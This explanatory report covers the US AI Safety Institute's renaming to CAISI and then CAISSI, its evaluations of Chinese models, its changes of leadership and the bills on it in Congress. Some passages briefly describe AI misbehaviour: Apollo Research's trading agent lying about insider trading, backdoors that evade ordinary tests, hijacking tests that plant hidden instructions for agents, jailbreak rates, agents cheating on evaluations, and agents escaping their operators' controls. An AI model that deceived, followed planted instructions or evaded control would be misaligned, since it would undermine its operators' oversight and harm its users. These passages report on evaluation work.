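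NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped references to labelling synthetic content and to developing tools for authenticating content and tracking its origin. One working group was now to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position". The changes affected substance as well as tone, because the Commerce Department had made the authentication of AI-generated content one of the institute's first tasks in 2023.

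Smith (2025) noted in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that the new phrases came almost directly from the order of 23 January. Stella Biderman, executive director of Eleuther, a non-profit that worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". WIRED could not establish whether anyone in the White House had taken part.

A month after British ministers took bias out of their institute's remit, the new American agreement kept the word but changed which differences members should look for. Fairness researchers study whether a system treats people differently because of, for example, their income or sex. One researcher at a partner organisation, who asked WIRED for anonymity for fear of reprisals, warned that such discrimination might now go unchecked. The January order did not define "ideological bias", but the phrase points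 to the political slant of a model's answers. The British career-advice test could also be used to look for this slant, by varying the user's party instead of their sex.

The effect of this is harder to determine. WIRED was unsure whether the wording would make much difference to most researchers. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners, at an agency with a reputation for staying out of politics. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted in 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium kept "safety" in its title for about a year longer than the institute did, before becoming the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium.

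### Lutnick's announcement of 3 June

As late as 29 May, the administration planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). One of them had seen an early draft of a press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Five days later, the administration had dropped both "safety" and "leadership" from the name. Lutnick did not explain the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

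The department described the center's tasks in an introductory sentence and six points. Comparing these tasks with the October 2024 memorandum and the institute's earlier work shows which were new.

| Task announced in June 2025 | Did the old institute have it? |
|---|---|
| Act as industry's main contact in the federal government | Yes |
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Yes, but its guidance also covered safety and trustworthiness |
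| Make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for national security risks | Yes, with a longer list of risks |
| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Yes |
| Compare American AI with that of adversaries, and study the adoption of foreign AI | No |
| Look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology | No, though it worked with foreign governments |
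| Ensure US dominance of international AI standards | Partly: it worked on standards, but without this aim |

### The tasks that carried over

Lutnick's center was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, a role the institute already had: a White House fact sheet of October 2024 had called it industry's "primary port of contact". This lets a company with a new model deal with one technically competent office, which then brings in the other agencies. Under Biden, the stated purpose of the contact was to help test frontier models for "safety, security, and trustworthiness". Lutnick wanted testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems", which adds the promotion of the technology and leaves out safety.

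The voluntary standards and agreements also predated the renaming, and the center gained no power to make companies cooperate. But Lutnick narrowed the guidance the center would write. In 2024 the White House had asked for advice on managing risks to safety, security and trustworthiness, with a section on social risks such as people using models to harass or impersonate others. The June announcement mentioned only guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems".

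The center was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The memorandum had listed the same three subjects in the same order, followed by a fourth, "system autonomy". Elsewhere it called for the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious behaviour by themselves or automate the development of other dangerous models. These abilities bear directly on loss of control, which Lutnick's list does not mention.

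The department did not define "demonstrable", and the word could be read to include or exclude loss of control. A laboratory can demonstrate some of the relevant behaviour, as Apollo Research did when its trading agent lied about insider trading, but a sceptic might exclude loss of control as speculative. "Such as" also leaves the list open. The center could test for autonomy without contradicting the announcement, but it no longer had an explicit instruction to do so.

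Cooperation with other agencies continued the work of the TRAINS Taskforce. Lutnick named three of the taskforce's members as partners, the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and added the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. He did not name the National Institutes of Health, the taskforce's medical research member.

### Foreign AI and foreign rules

The TRAINS Taskforce had been created partly to keep adversaries from misusing American technology. Lutnick added the concern that Americans would depend on technology built by adversaries. The center was to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden function triggered by a particular input, so a model that has one can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave. The center was also to study "malign foreign influence", which might include a chatbot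 that repeats a government's propaganda. The announcement therefore still covered deceptive models and manipulated information, but only in connection with adversaries.

Comparing American and foreign capabilities is different from looking for dangers. An American official can learn about the competition from a Chinese model's progress in mathematics, whether or not the model can harm anyone. In October 2024 the White House had asked the institute to test general abilities such as mathematics and writing code, but had assigned the assessment of America's competitive position to its own economic advisers. The institute's remit therefore already covered the testing methods, but not monitoring the international race.

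Under the clause on foreign regulation, the center was to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a role closer to a trade negotiator's. Kelly's institute had worked with other governments mainly to develop the science of testing. The new role could conflict with the center's testing, because a test that exposed a serious weakness in an American model could give a foreign government a good reason to regulate it. The department did not explain how the center would combine candid testing with advocacy for the companies it tested.

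A government can pursue "dominance" of international standards by sending experts to the committees, supplying the first drafts and getting its own companies to adopt a testing method early. It cannot impose the method on other countries, but foreign regulators and customers may then ask for it, which gives an advantage to companies that already use it. Lutnick had described much the same ambition at his hearing.

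A critic in Tech Policy Press thought these two clauses put the international network of AI safety institutes in question, because the center was interested in "capture" rather than collaboration. The same writer admitted it would be naive to think the old institute had not also served American dominance. Biden's memorandum supports that point, since it declared that the United States "must lead the world's development" of safe AI, though it also called for global norms developed with allies and based on international law and human rights.

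### What the announcement left out

Apart from the institute's old name, the word "safety" does not appear in the announcement. Several duties from the October 2024 memorandum are missing as well:

- **Rights.** Where appropriate, the institute's testing was to address privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression, and the safety of individuals and groups.
- **Timing.** The memorandum called for a lasting ability to test models before release. Lutnick did not say at what stage the center would test them.
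- **Reporting.** The institute was to send the president a report at least once a year, with its findings and its view of whether developers' remedies had worked.
- **Warnings to developers.** If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer.

These omissions matter less than they would in a revised directive, because the memorandum is a long legal instruction, the announcement is a one-page press release, and Lutnick did not say whether the memorandum still applied. Some of the old duties may also have gone largely unperformed. The institute had 180 days to issue the broader guidance and start the required tests, and that deadline fell in April 2025, under Trump. Still, the announcement's brevity probably doesn't fully explain the loss of emphasis on rights, which matches what NIST had removed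 from its partners' agreement in March.

The remaining tasks are mostly about national security. The British and American announcements covered much the same subjects, although only the British put "security" in their institute's name. "Standards and innovation" suggests an office that helps companies agree on technical methods, which was only part of the center's work.

### "No longer be limited by these standards"

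In the announcement, Lutnick claimed that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." In the next sentence, he said the center would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvão (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

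Grammatically, "these standards" can refer only to the censorship and regulations in the previous sentence, since Lutnick had not yet mentioned any other standards. On that reading, he was rejecting compulsory rules but keeping the state's security requirements and the voluntary standards that industry would help write. That position is coherent, although he used the word "standards" for all three.

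The factual claim is weaker, because the institute's tests were voluntary. Biden's order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025), but Trump had revoked it in January. Renaming the institute in June therefore did not free innovators from any binding rule. As for censorship, the October memorandum had listed freedom of expression among the rights that testing should consider.

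Lutnick also did not say what "our national security standards" were, who would decide whether a model met them, or what would happen if it failed. The announcement did not give the center the power to stop a model's release.

NIST used milder language. In slides presented to an advisory committee on 10 June, its acting director described the center as a contact for industry that would stay inside NIST (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). The slide on the change does not mention censorship, foreign regulation or dominance. It is only one slide and omits most of the center's tasks, but the agency evidently did not choose to show its advisers the political lines.

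### Continuity, change or protection

News outlets differed in how much change they saw in the announcement. FedScoop thought the name signalled a move from "safety" toward rapid development, but found the primary role "more or less the same". In *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), Nextgov expected testing and guidance to continue alongside support for light regulation. MeriTalk, another government technology site, took Lutnick to mean that safety would remain a concern even though the word had been dropped from the name. Broadband Breakfast saw a turn toward national security and deregulation, and connected it with the administration's support for a ten-year ban on new state AI laws.

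Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had fought the staff cuts, emphasized continuity. Its press release, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), quoted Carson on "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", which he credited to support from both parties, industry and the public. He pointed to the center's work on vulnerabilities and model evaluation. The overlap with the 2024 memorandum supports his claim on national security testing, but it does not cover the duties on rights, which were also part of the institute's mission on paper. Carson's group wanted Congress to give the center more resources and authority, so it had a reason to stress what both parties could support.

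Paulo Carvão first commented that the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to standards and moved the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) took a stronger line in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They argued that an institution's name reflects how people understand its purpose, and that the government had moved from a vision of long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to one that put "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

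The new international tasks and the missing duties support their reading, but "above all" goes too far because the document still gives so much room to testing for weapons and cyber attacks. They also overstated the contrast with the old institute. When Kelly announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, she said in the NIST release that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". Lutnick gave security that role and made American competitiveness a separate task.

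The new name may also have protected a body that the administration might otherwise have closed. The best testimony for this comes from Biderman, who told WIRED in March that it did not surprise her that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". Her account fits the draft that Axios described, in which officials were preparing a new name for largely unchanged responsibilities, and the final list of tasks, which reused Biden's wording. A new name also let supporters present the center as something other than a Biden project. MacKenzie's press release, for instance, traced NIST's work on frontier AI back to Trump's first term.

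Republicans later defended the center. In a June 2026 letter on the website of the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, they praised it as a "trusted resource" for leading American AI companies. This is at best indirect evidence that the new name mattered, because the center had by then done a year of work that they could have admired under any name.

Other facts count against the theory. Biderman was an outside partner talking about the March agreement, three months before the institute was renamed. The feared dismissals would have affected new employees across NIST, and WIRED reported that dozens had been dismissed by March. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI expertise before he took office. The abandoned name, "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", can support either side, because some officials evidently believed that the body could survive with "safety" in its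 title, but someone overruled them within days. Protection is a plausible motive, particularly for the March changes, but none of this evidence shows that anyone planned to close the institute.

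## What the American center did as CAISI, June 2025 to September 2026

The center spent most of its first fifteen months as CAISI testing models and working out how to test them. It also started developing standards for AI agents, though most of that work was still at an early stage in 2026. Its best-documented project was a series of comparisons between Chinese and American models, a task the old institute did not have. In 2026 the White House removed the center's new head after four days, and the administration reportedly stopped the center from publishing for several weeks. Officials also made major decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that year with little input from the center.

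### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the White House released the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January. It recommended more than 90 federal actions and named NIST in over 25 of them, according to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March. Several of these actions repeated tasks that Lutnick had already announced. NIST was to develop the science of measuring AI models, build and update national security evaluations, and write guidelines to help other agencies run their own evaluations.

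Two of the White House's tasks for NIST were more openly political. The first was to examine Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". The second was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

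The slides list five focus areas for the center: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Neither "safety" nor "standards" appears among them. The center's new name includes "Standards," but it shared that work with a separate NIST division, the Information Technology Laboratory, under which NIST listed the aim to "dominate in the AI technical standards arena."

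### Guidance and early work on standards

The center's main standards project was the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it started in February 2026 with the laboratory and the National Science Foundation. According to Executive Gov, a news site on government business, the initiative's three priorities were to promote industry-led standards for agents and American leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives an instruction from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to do. NIST presented the initiative as a way to strengthen American dominance in AI.

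The center began the initiative by asking the public about threats to agents and ways to measure their security, and by late March it had received about 400 responses. Meanwhile, NIST had published outlines of two "zero drafts", early texts meant to give standards organisations a head start. One covered AI testing and the other documentation of models and datasets. NIST was still planning a workshop on high-security data centers, another Action Plan task, and a study of where existing standards for them fell short.

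The center produced more work on testing methods. The draft NIST AI 800-2 set out practices for automated evaluations, intended to make results valid and reproducible. NIST also lists AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 among the center's publications. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse results. For example, a score on 200 questions can describe performance on those questions alone or estimate performance on all questions of that kind, and the estimate is more uncertain. AI 800-4 reviews how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The center also planned guidelines on agent security and on preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

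None of these documents is binding, but voluntary guidance can later become mandatory. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, cites NIST's guide to protecting sensitive government information, which began as advice and became a condition of defense contracts. The center has taken a step in that direction through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluating AI systems when the government buys them.

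Less of the center's public work concerned the "innovation" in its name. In March 2026, NIST and the White House science office were holding roundtables on obstacles to AI adoption in health care, finance and education. NIST hoped to turn the results into a list of evaluation projects for the center.

### Testing agreements with five companies

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The old institute had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new agreements built on previously announced partnerships, which officials had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, but it does not say which terms changed. Government evaluators could still test models before and after public release, although Lutnick's announcement had not mentioned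 pre-release access.

According to NIST's slides, such agreements give the center privileged access to a model, and the center shares its results with the company in confidence. The company also waives its terms of service so that testers can jailbreak the model (use prompts designed to get past its safeguards). Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an exploit might still be able to write one, so evaluators who see only the refusal learn little about what someone who stole the weights could do.

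The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST reported that the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The National Institutes of Health was still a member in March, although Lutnick had not named it among the center's partners.

By the time of the announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. So the security work continued on a considerable scale, but outsiders can check little of it. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the former official counted only five published reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026. Later in May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we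 need*.

The national security tests covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the same areas as Lutnick's "demonstrable risks". The March slides do not list autonomy or loss of control as a separate category, but they mention published research on how agents cheat on standardised evaluations, which concerns the system's own behaviour. "Safety" also remained in at least one job title. Transformer described Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as the center's head of AI safety.

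### DeepSeek and "adversary AI"

The center published its first large comparison of American and Chinese AI on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had become popular by releasing powerful open-weight models. The center tested three of them (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies.

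Lutnick introduced the result as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. He said American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center used the terms "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) in its own findings.

The table combines figures from NIST's summary with details from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* and Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

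| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks solved (Cybench) | V3.1: 40% | GPT-5: 74% |
| Software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | V3.1: 55% | 63–67% |
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Agents hijacked into sending phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | GPT-5: 0% |
| Answers matching misleading CCP narratives, in English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% |
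| The same, in Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% |

In a hijacking test, evaluators hide instructions in material that an agent reads during an ordinary task, then see whether it follows them. The large gaps on the hijacking and jailbreak tests mattered to any company considering building on DeepSeek's models. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" fits the cyber results but not the science and mathematics results, where Cybernews reported only small American leads. The political differences were also modest in absolute terms, at least in English, although NIST's summary said that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives.

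NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. As Cybernews pointed out, this finding rested on comparing V3.1 with a single small model, GPT-5-mini, which cost 35 percent less on average. The center chose GPT-5-mini because it performed at a similar level to V3.1, and a comparison with a much stronger model would have been less meaningful. But a comparison of two models does not show that Chinese AI in general is more expensive.

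The report also came late. The former official, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalled in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the center had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 percent between January and the time of the report.

### How far behind? DeepSeek V4 Pro

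CAISI published its next DeepSeek evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. It aimed to express the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. The published results referred to "PRC" models throughout and included no statement from Lutnick.

The method comes from psychometrics, where examiners use a statistical technique called item response theory to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The center treated AI models as the students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

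pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The center estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains, giving each domain equal weight. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The center then converted the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

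V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solved half the time. The closest match to V4 Pro in the center's data was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

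DeepSeek's technical report had given a more favorable account, in which V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The two assessments differ mainly because they used different tests. V4 Pro was within a few points of the American models in mathematics and on graduate-level science questions, but it trailed by much more on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a set of hard cyber challenges the scores were 32 and 71, though the center had estimated V4 Pro's from a subset of the tasks.

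The center committed to its benchmark suite in advance to guard against the charge that it had picked tests to make DeepSeek look weak. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. PortBench is private, so developers are unlikely to have trained models on its tasks, but DeepSeek cannot check the score. A single ability figure also does not show whether a model is slightly behind everywhere or level in mathematics and far behind in programming, so the eight-month gap is best read as an average over the tasks the center chose.

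This time the cost comparison favored the Chinese model. The center looked for American models of similar ability and price, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks compared, ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The center's publication of this result is some evidence that its measurements did not simply follow Lutnick's message.

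### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on it, compared with 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

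The center's findings on GLM-5.2's security were mixed. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it seemed sturdier than other open-weight models but less sturdy than closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

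The center tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but reached the closed American models through their public services, where the companies' extra filters were active. It acknowledged that tests through Z.ai's service might have given different results. The comparison is fair for people who download the weights, who can also remove the model's refusals altogether, as the center noted. It is less relevant to people who use Z.ai's own service.

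Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The center reported that claim alongside its own finding that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The center also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests; scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

CAISI carried out its next assessment jointly with the British institute. When they still had their old names, the two bodies had tested American models together before release. On 23 July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model and before its weights were due to become available for download. The main test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, GLM-5.2 reached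 step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six or seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The test network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. The estimate of its overall cyber ability was uncertain because it relied on that benchmark alone.

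Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August, after delaying it two weeks for more safety testing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the center published its assessment on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the center found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

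Other testers agreed that the model was powerful but disagreed about the size of the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and estimated a longer lag.

| Model | The center's estimate | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months, overall | DeepSeek: comparable to models about 2 months old |
| GLM-5.2 | Comparable to models about 6 months older overall and 4 months older on cyber | AI Security Institute: 4 to 7 months on cyber |
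| GLM-5.3 | About 4 months on cyber | Barry: 6 to 7 months on cyber |

The British figures for GLM-5.2 help explain the spread. The model was four months behind on short tasks that test one skill and seven months behind on long simulated attacks, so a different mix of tasks can change the estimated gap by months without any error.

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular, a security research firm, independently found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai did not immediately respond when asked about Irregular's findings.

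### Removed directors and withheld reports

The center's technical work continued through repeated changes of leadership in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's head. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and left in July after three months. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the center's acting director.

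Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The halt lasted less than seven weeks. The center finished its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed within a week.

When the reports resumed, they no longer covered propaganda or censorship. The GLM-5.2 assessment covers general capabilities, cyber skills, agent security and safeguards. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick why the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, and whether it would test future Chinese models for them. The Action Plan had asked for this work, but it asked for publication only "as appropriate", so officials could keep the results private. The center may have continued the tests without publishing the results.

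### A small part in the largest decisions

The center also had little influence when the government intervened against American models. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer described the center as "only peripherally involved" in these decisions. The Commerce Department, the center's parent, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but Transformer reported that the outcome came from a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

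Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' technical abilities, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before that model went offline. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. The center was thus testing models and acting as industry's contact, as its announcement had described. Others decided what to do about the results, and no law required them or the companies to listen to the center.

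Transformer compared the center unfavorably with its British counterpart. The British institute also lacks regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. In the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. The lack of credit suggests that the center found none but doesn't prove it, because the center shares its results with companies in confidence.

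The center had about $15 million for 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a loan from a federal technology fund that was spread over two years. By Transformer's count, the British institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The former State Department official thought that $60 million a year would pay for a strong operation with regular tests of Chinese models. That is four times what the center had but less than the British budget.

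The center's standing could improve. Transformer noted that it would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary AI model standards the White House was pursuing. It also had a reputation for having some of the best technical staff in Washington, though frequent changes of director and a small budget make them harder to keep.

### Bills to put the center into law

Because no statute established the center, the commerce secretary could rename it or change its duties by announcement. On 26 February 2026, Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to give the center a basis in statute. An earlier version had passed the Senate commerce committee in 2024 but did not become law.

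The Senate bill would write the center into law and require NIST to develop methods for attacking and defending AI systems in tests, cybersecurity toolkits, and standards for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, MeriTalk reported. A year earlier, NIST had removed work on tracing such content from its agreement with research partners. The bill also calls for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. It would create a coalition with allies to work on global standards and exclude China unless China met certain trade conditions.

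The House bill, Republican Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, would rename the body again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would keep the abbreviation CAISI but replace "Standards" with "Security", which would more accurately describe most of the center's published testing. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

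Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule capped the amount the bill could authorise. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on the number of technical experts the center could hire, saying the right number was not yet clear. The committee's chairman promised to revisit the funding before the bill went further, but by early summer neither the House nor the Senate bill had become law.

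Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a more ambitious plan in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the center, move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft lost most of the Democratic support it needed because it would also override many state AI laws.

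The committee's bill calls only for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some lawmakers had discussed moving the center to the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). They worried that the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with the center's safety work.

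## The second American renaming, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, while Congress was still considering bills to give CAISI a permanent name, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By 16 October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It kept almost the same list of tasks, and its first publication under the new name dealt with AI agents that escape their operators' controls.

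### Executive Order 14434

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025, when he launched the AI Action Plan and called the technology "pure genius". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he tried "supreme intelligence" as a replacement in December 2025 and polled his followers on several options, including "superior" and "extreme", on 19 September 2026. Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that all American documents would use "super". A State Department official then instructed American diplomats to make the change in their documents and positions.

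A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that is not a statute. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting".

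*What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute and does not require agencies to rewrite earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts or grants. The order imposes no obligations on private parties and has no enforcement provision. The firm still advised companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, because it is unclear how an agency that does not "acknowledge" a term will treat a document that uses it.

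The part of the order that could have the most legal effect gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence". He also had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of "artificial intelligence", and to suggest matching amendments to other laws. Only Congress could turn the proposal into law. News coverage through the end of November gives no sign that he delivered or published one. He may have delivered it privately, since the order does not specify whether the text must become public.

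### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

Until Congress acts, "super intelligence" in federal documents has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), another law firm's summary, paraphrases that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, and so influence real or virtual environments.

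Researchers already used "superintelligence", normally written as one word, with a different meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls it "an existing term of art". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), scientists use it for AI that is better than humans at every conceivable task. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* defines it more loosely as a hypothetical AI that significantly exceeds human capabilities in many ways. The statute, unlike both of these descriptions, does not set a standard of ability.

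A spam filter shows the difference. Suppose an agency's filter has learned from thousands of messages that employees marked as junk. A new message arrives offering a prize; the filter estimates a 98 percent chance that it is spam and moves it out of the inbox. The filter satisfies every part of the statutory definition:

- It is a machine-based system.
- People set its objective, which is to keep junk away from employees.
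- It makes a prediction (98 percent) and a decision (to move the message).
- The decision changes a virtual environment, the inbox.

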